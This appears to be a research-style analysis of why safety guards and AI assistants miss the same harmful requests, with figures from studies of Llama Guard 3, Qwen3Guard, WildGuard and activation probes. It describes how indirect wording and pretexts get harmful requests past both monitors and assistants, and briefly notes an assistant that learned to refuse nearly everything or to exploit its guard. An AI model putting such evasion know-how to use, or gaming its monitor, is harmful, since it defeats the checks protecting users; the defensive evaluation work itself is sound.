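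The experiment showed that separate development and high accuracy, which people mistake for independence, do not guarantee it. Programmers who had not worked together wrote separate, highly reliable programs, but the programs failed together about ten times as often as chance would predict. The programmers came from two universities, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both. A developer who buys a guard with excellent benchmark results from another company has no more reason than Airbus did to assume that its errors are independent of the assistant's.

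Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding of the problem. The program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which some students did by measuring the angle between them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37. The first program failed every test that the second did, but the φ for these failures is only about 0.40 because the failure rates are so different.

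Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most were written by students with little professional experience. They also didn't conclude that redundancy was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (*Modelling software design diversity*, 2001) note that when the experimenters grouped the programs into threes and took a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were still considerably worse than some single programs.

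### How difficulty makes errors coincide

People can make correlated errors without sharing a misunderstanding, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this variation in difficulty is enough to rule out independence.

Their argument imagines a population of programmers who could all write the same program. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of their programs that would fail on it. This is a natural measure of how difficult the input is. Now pick two programs from the population at random, without letting the choice of one affect the choice of the other. On any particular input, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs the programs will meet gives

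chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result of multiplying the two failure probabilities. The variance is never negative, and two programs from the same population fail independently, on average, only if it is zero. That requires every input to be equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Programs that rarely fail can still depart from independence, because the departure comes from variation in difficulty rather than from its level.

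Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The gap is small because the conditions are similar. It can be much larger for reliable programs that fail only on a few difficult inputs. In a made-up example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%, whereas multiplying the individual failure rates gives 0.0034%. Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a majority-voting system would need to get its failure rate below one in a billion. For one plausible spread of difficulty, it would need 17, whereas assuming independence gave 5.

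The same thing happens with harmful requests. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 are easy to recognize, such as a plain request for bomb-making instructions, and 100 are hard, perhaps because the user has hidden the purpose in an innocent-looking question. Filters A and B each miss one in thirty of the easy requests and 70% of the hard ones. Within each class, their errors are completely independent:

| Requests | Number | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
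|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Hard | 100 | 70 | 70 | 49 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Each filter misses 10% of the 1,000 requests, so if they failed independently, 10 requests would get past both. Instead, 50 do, and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.44. The misses overlap because hard requests make up only 10% of the total but 70% of those that get past A, and B is bad at hard requests too. This can happen even if neither filter copies the other or shares its training data.

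φ also depends on the mix of requests. If 200 of the 1,000 requests are hard, φ rises to 0.51 although the filters haven't changed. On the easy requests alone it is 0. It is also 0 on the hard requests alone, where the filters are perfectly independent and still let through 49%. A researcher who tested them only on difficult jailbreaks could truthfully report that their errors were independent, and a developer might wrongly take this as good news.

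Sorting a benchmark into categories of harm and multiplying the miss rates within each category gives a better estimate than multiplying the overall rates. The estimate is exact in the table above because every request within a class is equally hard, but real categories contain both easy and hard requests. Littlewood and colleagues expect errors to remain positively correlated within most classes, so the estimate will usually still be too low. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to hardware components whose chance of failing varies with their operating conditions.

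### Filters that find different requests hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs tend to be hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They considered programs written with deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty across inputs. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two patterns. This can be negative, so in theory the two programs can fail together less often than independent programs would.

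Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests are hard only for A, another 100 are hard only for B, and the other 800 are easy for both. Each filter still misses 70% of the requests that are hard for it and one in thirty of the rest, or 10% overall. But about 6 requests get past both, compared with 10 for independent filters and 50 when the same requests were hard for both.

It is hard to know in advance that two methods will differ in this helpful way. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty patterns in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. They do think different methods will always produce somewhat different patterns of difficulty, so using them should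 reduce joint failures if the programs are equally reliable.

A very different filter may also be much less accurate, so independence alone does not make a pair better. Two similar filters that each miss 10% of requests, and jointly miss 5%, are better than one of them paired with a completely independent filter that misses 60%. The independent pair misses 10% of 60%, or 6%.

Nuclear and other safety engineers approach the problem from the other end, by estimating how many failures have a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. Engineers have been modelling them since at least Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. The usual tool is the *beta factor*, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that takes out the other components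 too. If two filters have the same miss rate p, and their remaining misses are independent, then

joint miss rate ≈ β·p + ((1 − β)·p)².

With miss rates of 10% and a joint miss rate of 4.9%, β is about 0.46, so a little under half of each filter's misses would come from something that defeats both. Base64 encoding is a plausible cause, since it defeated most of the guards that Wu and colleagues tested.

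The beta factor suits causes that either defeat every layer or have no effect, such as a flood in a room that holds all the backup pumps. But the difficulty of a request varies by degree, so a vague request might get past one guard in five and a vaguer one might get past half. A β between 0 and 1 also can't describe filters that fail together less often than independent ones would. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could fully capture how filters fail together, because the chance of joint failure varies from one input to the next. Their objection also applies to φ. A value measured on a benchmark summarizes that benchmark fairly but may be a poor guide to a service whose users send different requests.

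### Deciding what counts as a miss

To calculate φ, a researcher has to know which requests each layer missed. This is simple for a guard that reads requests, because it either flags a harmful request or doesn't. For an assistant, someone has to read each response and decide whether it is harmful. A large test has too many responses for people to read, so another language model usually grades them, and it makes mistakes too.

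Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight assistants with 264 harmful prompts, first as written and then inside jailbreaks. They used several language models as graders and calibrated them against human labels. The graders tended to label safe responses as unsafe. Maple and colleagues also had to leave one of their twelve jailbreaks out of the results because the graders couldn't handle it. Across all the assistants, unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7% under attack. But three of the larger assistants seemed safer under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues suggest grading errors as one possible explanation.

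Grading errors can raise or lower φ. Suppose an assistant and a guard each miss 10% of harmful requests, with a φ of 0.43. If the grader wrongly marks a random tenth of the assistant's safe responses as harmful, the assistant's measured miss rate rises to 19% and φ falls to about 0.30. These errors add apparent misses that are unrelated to the guard's, so the two layers look more independent than they are.

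Mislabeled requests have the opposite effect. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 requests in a harmful test set are really harmless, and two filters correctly let all 50 through while each independently missing 10% of the truly harmful requests. The researcher counts the 50 as joint misses and gets a φ of 0.31, when the true value is 0. A high φ could therefore mean that the filters share a weakness or that the benchmark labels some harmless requests as harmful. Reading the joint misses by hand is a good way to find out, and there are usually few enough to make this practical.

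The judges in Yang's study could refer an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Whether these referrals count as misses depends on whether a human is there to review them. Yang calculated every result both ways, and the choice reversed five conclusions.

Small test sets are a further problem because joint misses are rare when the filters are good. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of requests will jointly miss an average of one in a set of 100, and there is a 37% chance that they will jointly miss none. Finding no joint misses in such a set is therefore weak evidence of independence, and gives only a lower bound on Yang's number of layers. Testing for independence takes more requests as the filters become more reliable. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of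 Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability required of life-critical software, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

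## Recall on the requests the assistant would answer

Multiplying miss rates assumes that a guard's published recall also holds on the harmful requests that the assistant wrongly answers. Karne tested this and found that all seven monitors did worse on those requests than on the ones the assistant refused. On indirectly worded requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those the assistant refused and only 4% of those it answered. Recall on answered requests was much higher in tests that Meta and Ai2 published in 2024, and a 2026 test with a weakly trained assistant showed no drop.

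### What the published figure leaves out

Recall on answered requests is the share that a guard flags of the harmful requests the assistant would comply with. Published recall mixes these useful catches with the redundant ones, on requests that the assistant refuses anyway:

published recall = *a* × (recall on answered requests) + (1 − *a*) × (recall on refused requests),

where *a* is the share of the benchmark that the assistant answers. Better safety training makes *a* smaller, so the published figure depends less and less on the requests that matter. With an assistant that answers 2% of a benchmark, a guard could miss every one of those requests and still have a recall of 98%.

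A guard's developer can't measure this recall once for all customers, because it depends on which harmful requests each customer's assistant would answer. A tester has to send the requests to the particular assistant and grade its responses. Sending each request several times helps, since an assistant may refuse on one try and comply on the next. Karne thinks this takes few resources, since it requires a few thousand samples and a language model to judge them.

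### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared versions of each at three levels of directness. The indirect version only implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without any softening. The original wording was kept as whichever version it fitted, and a language model wrote the other two. Two language models checked that the versions asked for the same thing. Two people also checked 100 of the sets and agreed in 97% and 100% of cases.

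The assistant was Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight responses to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests (53%), 71 of the direct ones (11%) and 12 of the blunt ones (2%).

Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer form. To test whether the softer wording had made these requests mild enough to answer, Karne graded the answers against the original requests. For 297 of the 344 (86%), two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Two people read about 200 of the answers and judged nearly all of them to be usable help with the original request.

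Karne then ran seven monitors on the requests. Four were text guards. The other three read Gemma's activations: two activation probes, and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Each monitor had a threshold at which it flagged 1% of the harmless WildChat requests. The table gives recall at the two levels where Gemma answered enough requests for a useful comparison:

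| Monitor | Indirect, refused (307) | Indirect, answered (340) | Direct, refused (576) | Direct, answered (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 83% | 35% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 91% | 69% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 89% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 63% | 55% | 78% | 39% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 84% | 35% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 97% | 68% |
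| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 78% | 28% |

The usual figures for Llama Guard 3 at the direct level are misleading. It caught only 25 of the 71 requests that Gemma answered (35%), although it flagged 77% of all 647 requests and had an AUROC of 0.94, which might well have persuaded a developer to install it. About 475 of its 500 catches were requests that Gemma refused anyway. In total, 46 requests got past both Gemma and the guard, nearly three times the 16 or so predicted by multiplying their miss rates (11% for Gemma and 23% for the guard).

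The gap was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard on indirect requests, where it caught 55% of the answered requests and 63% of the refused ones, and the uncertainty is wide enough that there may be no gap. On direct requests, however, it caught twice as large a share of the refused requests as of the answered ones. The activation monitors caught more of the refused indirect requests than any text guard did, but less than a quarter of the answered indirect requests.

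If Gemma answers the milder requests and guards flag the more serious ones, some gap in recall between answered and refused requests would be reasonable at every level. To check this, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. With the four text guards pooled, recall in every category was higher on refused requests, at 1.13 to 1.88 times the recall on answered ones. This doesn't fully rule out a difference in seriousness, because a category such as fraud covers both minor and serious offences.

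The 344 requests that Gemma refused only when they were blunt give a cleaner comparison, since each request serves as its own control. As the wording softened, Gemma began to answer and the guards stopped flagging. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of all blunt requests and 15% of indirect ones. It passed 321 of the 344 in a wording that Gemma answered. Qwen3Guard passed 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153. Karne attributes this to the wording itself, partly because shifting Qwen3Guard's activations towards bluntness without changing the text made it flag requests it had passed.

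### How far the result extends

The wording in Karne's test is mostly artificial. A language model wrote 633 of the 647 indirect versions, instructed to avoid harmful vocabulary and to use devices such as a fictional frame or a harmless-sounding pretext. Nobody knows how often real users write this way. Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 requests in their original benchmark wording. The 340 answered requests are therefore a good sample of what can get past Gemma, but they can't be used to estimate what gets past it in ordinary use.

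A request counts as answered if at least one of eight tries succeeds, so the count includes requests that a user might have to repeat several times to get an answer. The judge model probably missed some answers, though, because the human annotators counted as compliance many responses that it had labelled as evasive.

Each request was a single message in English, not part of a conversation. The guards read only the requests, not Gemma's responses. At the blunt level, Llama Guard 3 caught 50% of the answered requests and 95% of the refused ones, but the 50% is six requests out of 12. Karne also dropped 29 requests, mostly about biology, because the model meant to reword them refused, so the test has thin coverage of one of the fields that developers worry about most.

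Nearly all the results are for one assistant, though Karne repeated the test of the text guards on Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. Llama Guard 3 again did much worse on the answered requests, and its recall was 3.4 times as high on the refused ones. The two recalls were about equal for gpt-oss-safeguard, but it let through 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen refused when they were worded bluntly and answered when they were softened. An automated grader rated 186 of the answers harmful. A guard with mediocre recall on all requests can satisfy premise 1 and still miss many harmful ones.

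### Looser thresholds and pairs of monitors

A developer who reads these figures might simply lower the threshold. Karne tried false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, and at every setting each monitor still caught a larger share of refused indirect requests than of answered ones. The number of requests that got through did fall, but by very different amounts:

| Guard | Let through at 1% false positives, of 344 | At 2% | At 10% |
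|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 177 | 133 | 39 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 164 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 112 | 108 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 309 | 272 |

(In this comparison gpt-oss-safeguard let through 162 requests at 1% instead of 153, because its verdicts vary from run to run. Its actual false-positive rate in the last column was 7.2%.)

A looser threshold solves much of the problem for WildGuard, but it also blocks one harmless message in ten, which few services could accept. Llama Guard 3 still let through 79% of the requests when it blocked the same share of harmless messages, so the threshold is not its main difficulty. Retraining Qwen3Guard on reworded requests raised its recall on answered requests far more than any threshold in this range did.

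The threshold at which a monitor flags 1% of harmless messages depends on which messages are used to set it. When Karne applied the WildChat thresholds to harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of them. Resetting each threshold to flag 1% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M messages raised the number of requests WildGuard missed from 177 to 258, and the number Qwen3Guard missed from 245 to 330.

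Adding a second monitor also increases false alarms. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold and a flag from either one blocking the request, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 of the 344 requests and flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. Alone, gpt-oss-safeguard let through 153 at its 1% threshold, and 116 when it flagged 1.8% of harmless requests. Most of the pair's improvement therefore came from tolerating more false alarms, which a developer can do without adding a second monitor.

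Karne then tightened both thresholds in each pair until the two monitors together flagged no more than 1% of harmless requests. None of the 21 possible pairs beat the best single monitor, which let through 153 requests. The best pair let through 163, but the difference is well within the margin of error, so the pair was not clearly worse. All seven monitors together let through 184. Averaging the ranks that WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard gave each request, instead of blocking on either verdict, reduced the number let through to 133. No other pair beat 153 this way.

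Karne's explanation is that the monitors miss the same kind of requests. This is true in that all of them do badly on these 344, but within the 344 their misses were fairly close to independent. If the two monitors in the best pair had missed requests independently, 149 would have got past both, compared with the actual 163. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence predicts, but never by more than 23. The best pair fails mainly because each monitor in it misses about two-thirds of the requests at the stricter threshold, so about 44% would get past both even if their misses were independent.

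### What a cut in violations measures

The best case for Llama Guard 3 comes from its developer, Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how much the guard lowered the violation rate of Meta's largest Llama 3 assistant, which has 405 billion parameters. The violation rate is the share of adversarial prompts that get a response violating Meta's safety policy.

This measure gives a guard no credit for redundant catches. A request that the assistant refuses isn't a violation in the first place, so flagging it leaves the rate unchanged. If *V* is the violation rate without the guard and *V*′ the rate with it, then

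recall on the assistant's misses = 1 − *V*′/*V*.

A 76% cut in violations means the guard stopped 76% of the harmful answers that would otherwise have gone out. This is the guard's recall on the harmful requests the assistant would have answered if it checks inputs, or on the harmful responses the assistant wrote if it checks outputs.

Meta tried the guard at both points, in eight languages. False refusals are relative to the assistant's own rate on borderline prompts, so +100% means that they doubled:

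| Language | Violations: input check | Output check | Both | False refusals: input check | Output check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −76% | −75% | −86% | +95% | +25% | +102% |
| German | −57% | −60% | −77% | +32% | +14% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | −54% | −71% | +60% | +14% | +62% |
| Portuguese | −51% | −57% | −65% | +35% | +13% | +39% |
| Spanish | −41% | −50% | −60% | +26% | +10% | +27% |
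| French | −38% | −45% | −59% | +27% | +4% | +29% |
| Thai | −43% | −39% | −51% | +37% | +8% | +39% |
| Italian | −34% | −34% | −48% | +27% | +5% | +29% |

In English, the input check stopped about three-quarters of the harmful answers. This is well above the 4% and 35% that Karne found for the same guard, and would be a substantial gain for any developer.

This is still lower than the guard's ordinary recall. In Meta's own evaluation, Llama Guard 3 classified English responses with a recall of 93.1% and a false-positive rate of 4.0%. At that recall, the output check would have missed about 7% of the assistant's real violations, but it missed 25%. In the other languages combined, the guard's recall as a classifier was 80.5%, while the output check stopped between 34% and 60% of violations. Different test data may explain part of the difference, but the output check's recall would also be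 lower if premise 1 failed.

The guard missed 24% of English violations when it checked inputs and 25% when it checked outputs. With both checks, it missed 14%, more than the 6% expected if the errors were independent. This is unsurprising, since the same model performed both checks.

The output check had the better trade-off in these results. In English it stopped almost as many violations as the input check and added about a quarter as many false refusals. Meta gives only relative increases, so the table doesn't show how many users would notice. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's set of cybersecurity tests, has absolute figures for that field. With Llama Guard 3 on both input and output, violations fell by 50.4% for the largest Llama 3 model and 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The false-refusal rate on borderline harmless requests was near zero for the assistant alone, 2% with only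 the output check, and 10% with both checks.

Meta's breakdown by category suggests that which check works better depends on the type of violation. For hate, the input check cut violations by 36% and the output check by 82%. For suicide and self-harm, the input check cut them by 62% and the output check by 31%. These percentages may come from very few violations. The three figures for hate (36%, 82% and, with both checks, 91%) would match catching 4, 9 and 10 violations out of 11. Meta also acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the results, because the benchmarks are internal.

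### The same guard around two assistants

Another test shows how much recall on answered requests depends on the assistant. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) placed five guards around two versions of Tulu 2, an open assistant. They used 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and 250 harmless prompts in the same style, and GPT-4 judged whether each response complied. The ordinary version answered 79.8% of the harmful prompts, while the version with extra safety training on similar jailbreaks answered 2.3%.

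The cut in successful attacks again gives each guard's recall on the answered prompts:

| Guard | Recall, ordinary Tulu 2 | Recall, safety-trained Tulu 2 | Harmless prompts refused with safety-trained Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 97% | 70% | 1.7% |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 84% | 61% | 16.8% |
| MD-Judge | 68% | 17% | 10.1% |
| Aegis-Guard, more permissive version | 59% | 26% | 4.0% |
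| Llama Guard 2 | 33% | 17% | 1.6% |

Both columns of recall use the same prompts and guards but different assistants. Every guard had lower recall with the safer assistant, because safety training made that assistant refuse most of the prompts that were easy to recognize as harmful, which left mostly harder prompts for the guards to catch.

In the headline result, WildGuard cut successful attacks from 79.8% to 2.4% while raising refusals of harmless prompts only from 0.0% to 0.4%. This impressive result supports Rao and colleagues in recommending the guard to developers who can't retrain their assistant, but it would poorly predict the guard's benefit for an assistant that already refuses most jailbreaks. WildGuard missed 3% of the attack prompts that the first assistant answered. If it had missed the same share with the safer assistant, only 0.07% of attacks would have succeeded, or one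 or two prompts in 2,000. The actual rate was 0.7%, or about 14 prompts. Even so, WildGuard blocked more than two-thirds of the attacks that had succeeded against the safer assistant, and raised refusals of harmless prompts by only half a percentage point.

The safety-trained assistant answered only about 46 prompts, so these recall figures are rough. Grading errors could also account for some of the drop. If GPT-4 wrongly counted ten harmless responses as compliance, the test would score them as misses when the guards correctly let them through. Ten such errors would lower WildGuard's recall from about 90% to 70% on 46 prompts, but would hardly change it on the 1,600 or so prompts that the ordinary Tulu 2 answered.

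The assistant at the other extreme refuses very little. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put a commercial classifier called Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. Qwen answered 527 of 720 harmful requests without the filter and 17 with it. Jev caught 96.8% of the requests Qwen answered without the filter and flagged 96.9% of all 720, so premise 1 held almost perfectly.

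This is what one would expect if the assistant's refusals hardly change the mix of requests. When an assistant answers three-quarters of a benchmark, the answered requests look much like the whole benchmark. Most of the 720 requests were also plainly harmful. On the 520 from AdvBench, which are direct instructions to do harm, the assistant's answers fell from 349 to 2. On the 200 from the XSTest test set, which more closely resemble harmless questions, they fell from 178 to 15. The researchers identified refusals by looking for stock phrases, and when one of them read 40 of the supposedly harmful answers, six were safe. Some of the 17 remaining answers may therefore have been harmless too.

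### Why the results differ

Wording probably explains most of the gap between the 4% and the 76% for Llama Guard 3. Meta's human-written prompts range from straightforward requests to sophisticated jailbreaks, and its published examples name the harm openly, while Karne's indirect requests avoid naming it. In Karne's study, Llama Guard 3's recall on answered requests rose from 4% to 35% when the requests were worded directly, with the assistant, the guard and the threshold unchanged.

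Recall also depends on how many false alarms the threshold allows. Karne allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary harmless requests, while Meta accepted a doubling of false refusals on borderline English prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter raised refusals from 3 to 27 of 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words. When they adjusted the threshold so that only 10 of the 250 went unanswered, the number of harmful requests that got an answer rose from 17 to 33. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports an extreme trade-off. With Llama Guard as an input check, the share of harmful Sorry-Bench requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused rose from 34.9% to 89.8%, so the guard caught about 84% of the requests the assistant would otherwise have answered. On a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the share with an acceptable outcome fell from an already low 13.6% to 2.6%.

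However, a stricter threshold can't fully explain Karne's result, because Llama Guard 3 let through 272 of the 344 reworded requests even when it was flagging a tenth of harmless traffic.

The drop also seems to occur only when the assistant does some filtering of its own. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found no sign of it in prompt injection detectors. Against two small assistants with no added defence, the attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught.

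An output check can reverse the gap because it reads the assistant's answer, which may be more explicit than the request. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a monitor that judges a jailbreak by its effect on the assistant's output. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output but only 81.5% of all attempts. Recall over all attempts understates the value of such a monitor because failed attempts produce no harmful output for it to detect.

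Output checks don't always have this advantage. Meta's output check stopped no more English violations than its input check did. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also had Jev review the assistant's responses when the request had a middling score. Jev saw each response without the request. Of the 79 responses it reviewed, it blocked seven to harmful requests and six to harmless ones. Karne did not run an output check on Gemma's answers to the 340 indirect requests. Graders who compared those answers with the original, blunt requests found most of the answers harmful, so a guard that reads responses might catch many that the input checks missed. However, it would have to recognize the harm without seeing the blunt request.

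## Why the guard and the assistant miss the same requests

Gemma and Llama Guard 3 come from rival companies, yet on Karne's directly worded requests they failed together almost three times as often as independent filters would have. Some requests are harder than others, which is enough to make errors coincide, but this doesn't explain what makes a request hard for both models. They might have learned from the same examples, inherited errors from similar pretraining, or relied on the same misleading cue. The guard might also be too limited to handle inputs that the assistant understands.

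The reason the guard and the assistant miss the same requests affects which guard a developer should choose. If the cause is shared data or a shared base model, buying a guard from another company should help. Changing supplier will do little if every model trained on harmful text learns the same cue. This second explanation has the best evidence so far, though much of it comes from a single study.

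### Overlapping training data

If shared examples cause shared misses, a guard should overlap most with an assistant whose safety training used the same data. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025) and Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describe where three guards came from. The last row of the table adds the activation probes that Karne trained:

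| Monitor | Starting model | Training text | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Answers by Llama 2 and Llama 3 to prompts from the public dataset hh-rlhf, plus other human and synthetic data | Not stated |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, version 3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | An earlier NVIDIA safety dataset, translations of it, and text by two Mixtral models | A mix of people and software; Qwen3-235B for the Mixtral text |
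| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 1.19 million human and synthetic samples, with unsafe answers from models such as Qwen2.5-72B | People for some; for the rest, a vote among Qwen models, including Qwen3-235B |
| Karne's probes | Activations of Gemma-4-31B | 3,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, Ai2's collection for training guards | Supplied with the collection |

The guards' training clearly overlaps. NVIDIA's guard combines a base model from Meta, text from Mistral's models and labels from an Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, which also helped label the data for Alibaba's own Qwen3Guard. If Qwen3-235B mistakes an indirect request for a harmless one, both guards can learn the mistake, and a developer who installs both may get a less independent second check than they would expect from two companies' products. Alibaba compared its labels, which were chosen by vote, with human ones and found an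 F1 above 90 out of 100, which is good but leaves room for errors.

Overlap with an assistant's training data is harder to document, because developers seldom list that data in full. The hh-rlhf prompts are one possible link, since Anthropic collected them to train an assistant. Meta also trained Llama Guard 3 on answers from earlier Llama assistants. This may be an advantage, because an output check could benefit from training on text like the assistant's. Meta used this guard with a Llama 3 assistant when it cut English violations by about three-quarters.

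Developers sometimes use a guard to train the assistant. Alibaba used Qwen3Guard to score the responses of a small assistant, Qwen3-4B, during reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its responses score higher. When the score depended only on the guard's verdict, the assistant learned to refuse almost everything. Alibaba then rewarded helpfulness as well, and the refusal rate dropped to about 5%. On a jailbreak test, WildGuard rated 98.1% of this assistant's responses safe, up from 64.7% before the training, but Qwen3-235B rated only 86.5% safe.

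The assistant was trained until its answers passed Qwen3Guard, so Qwen3Guard is likely to be a poor second check on the harmful answers that remain. Alibaba had a similar worry about measurement, so it used other models as judges to reduce the risk that the assistant had merely learned to exploit its guard.

Changing a guard's training data can change which requests it misses. Karne fine-tuned copies of Qwen3Guard and tested them on 105 indirect requests that Gemma answered. The original guard caught 24% of them. A copy trained on 450 other harmful requests in their original wording, along with ordinary harmless prompts, caught 42%. A copy also trained on 1,350 harmless prompts that sound harmful caught only 4%. These additional prompts came from OR-Bench, a test for assistants that refuse too much. Many of them are indirectly worded, so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect wording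 as a sign of safety.

This suggests that a guard and an assistant could acquire the same weakness without sharing any training examples. Developers of both want fewer false refusals, and an obvious remedy is to train on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Meta did this for Llama Guard 3 by adding multilingual benign prompts that language models tend to reject. Llama Guard 3 had the lowest recall on Karne's indirect requests, but attributing that to those prompts would be a guess.

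One could test the effect of shared data directly by training two guards from the same base model, one on the assistant's own safety data and the other on equally good data from elsewhere. If the first guard shared more misses with the assistant, the shared data would be the cause. Karne changed the guard's data but never matched it to Gemma's, so we can still only infer that shared data causes shared misses.

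### Similar models make similar mistakes

Sharing a base model ties a guard to an assistant more closely than sharing training examples, because the guard keeps most of what the base model learned. NVIDIA fine-tuned its guard by adding small adjustments to two kinds of weight matrix in the attention layers of Meta's model and left the rest unchanged. If inherited errors matter, a guard should share more misses with an assistant from its own model family than with one from another company. Models from different companies should still share some errors, because their developers pretrain them on much of the same public text.

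Two studies from 2025 show that language models do make similar mistakes, although neither tested guards. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Question set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
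|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than the random baseline. But this comparison overstates the models' similarity, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models with nothing in common will tend to choose the same well-designed trick option, just as students from different schools do.

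Kim and colleagues also estimated how much more often related models agree. On the Hugging Face questions, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, where architecture was often unknown, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 points more often. Choosing a guard from a different company would therefore remove only a small part of this agreement. The study also found correlated errors among 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

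These percentages can't be used as estimates of φ. They measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A guard that misses a harmful request has only one wrong verdict available, so two guards that both miss it always agree. The joint miss rate depends on how often both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer to this:

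similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to each possible answer. For yes-or-no verdicts, it reduces to an older measure called error consistency, which equals φ when the two filters have the same miss rate.

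Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which is how developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

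Their experiment with judges is more relevant to output checks. Nine models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since more accurate models get higher marks, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

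A judge tends to approve an answer containing a mistake it would have made itself. An output guard might do the same with harmful answers, but recognizing harm is different from knowing facts. A guard can flag bomb-making instructions without knowing whether they would work. Goel and colleagues also note that they have shown correlation, not causation. Establishing the cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

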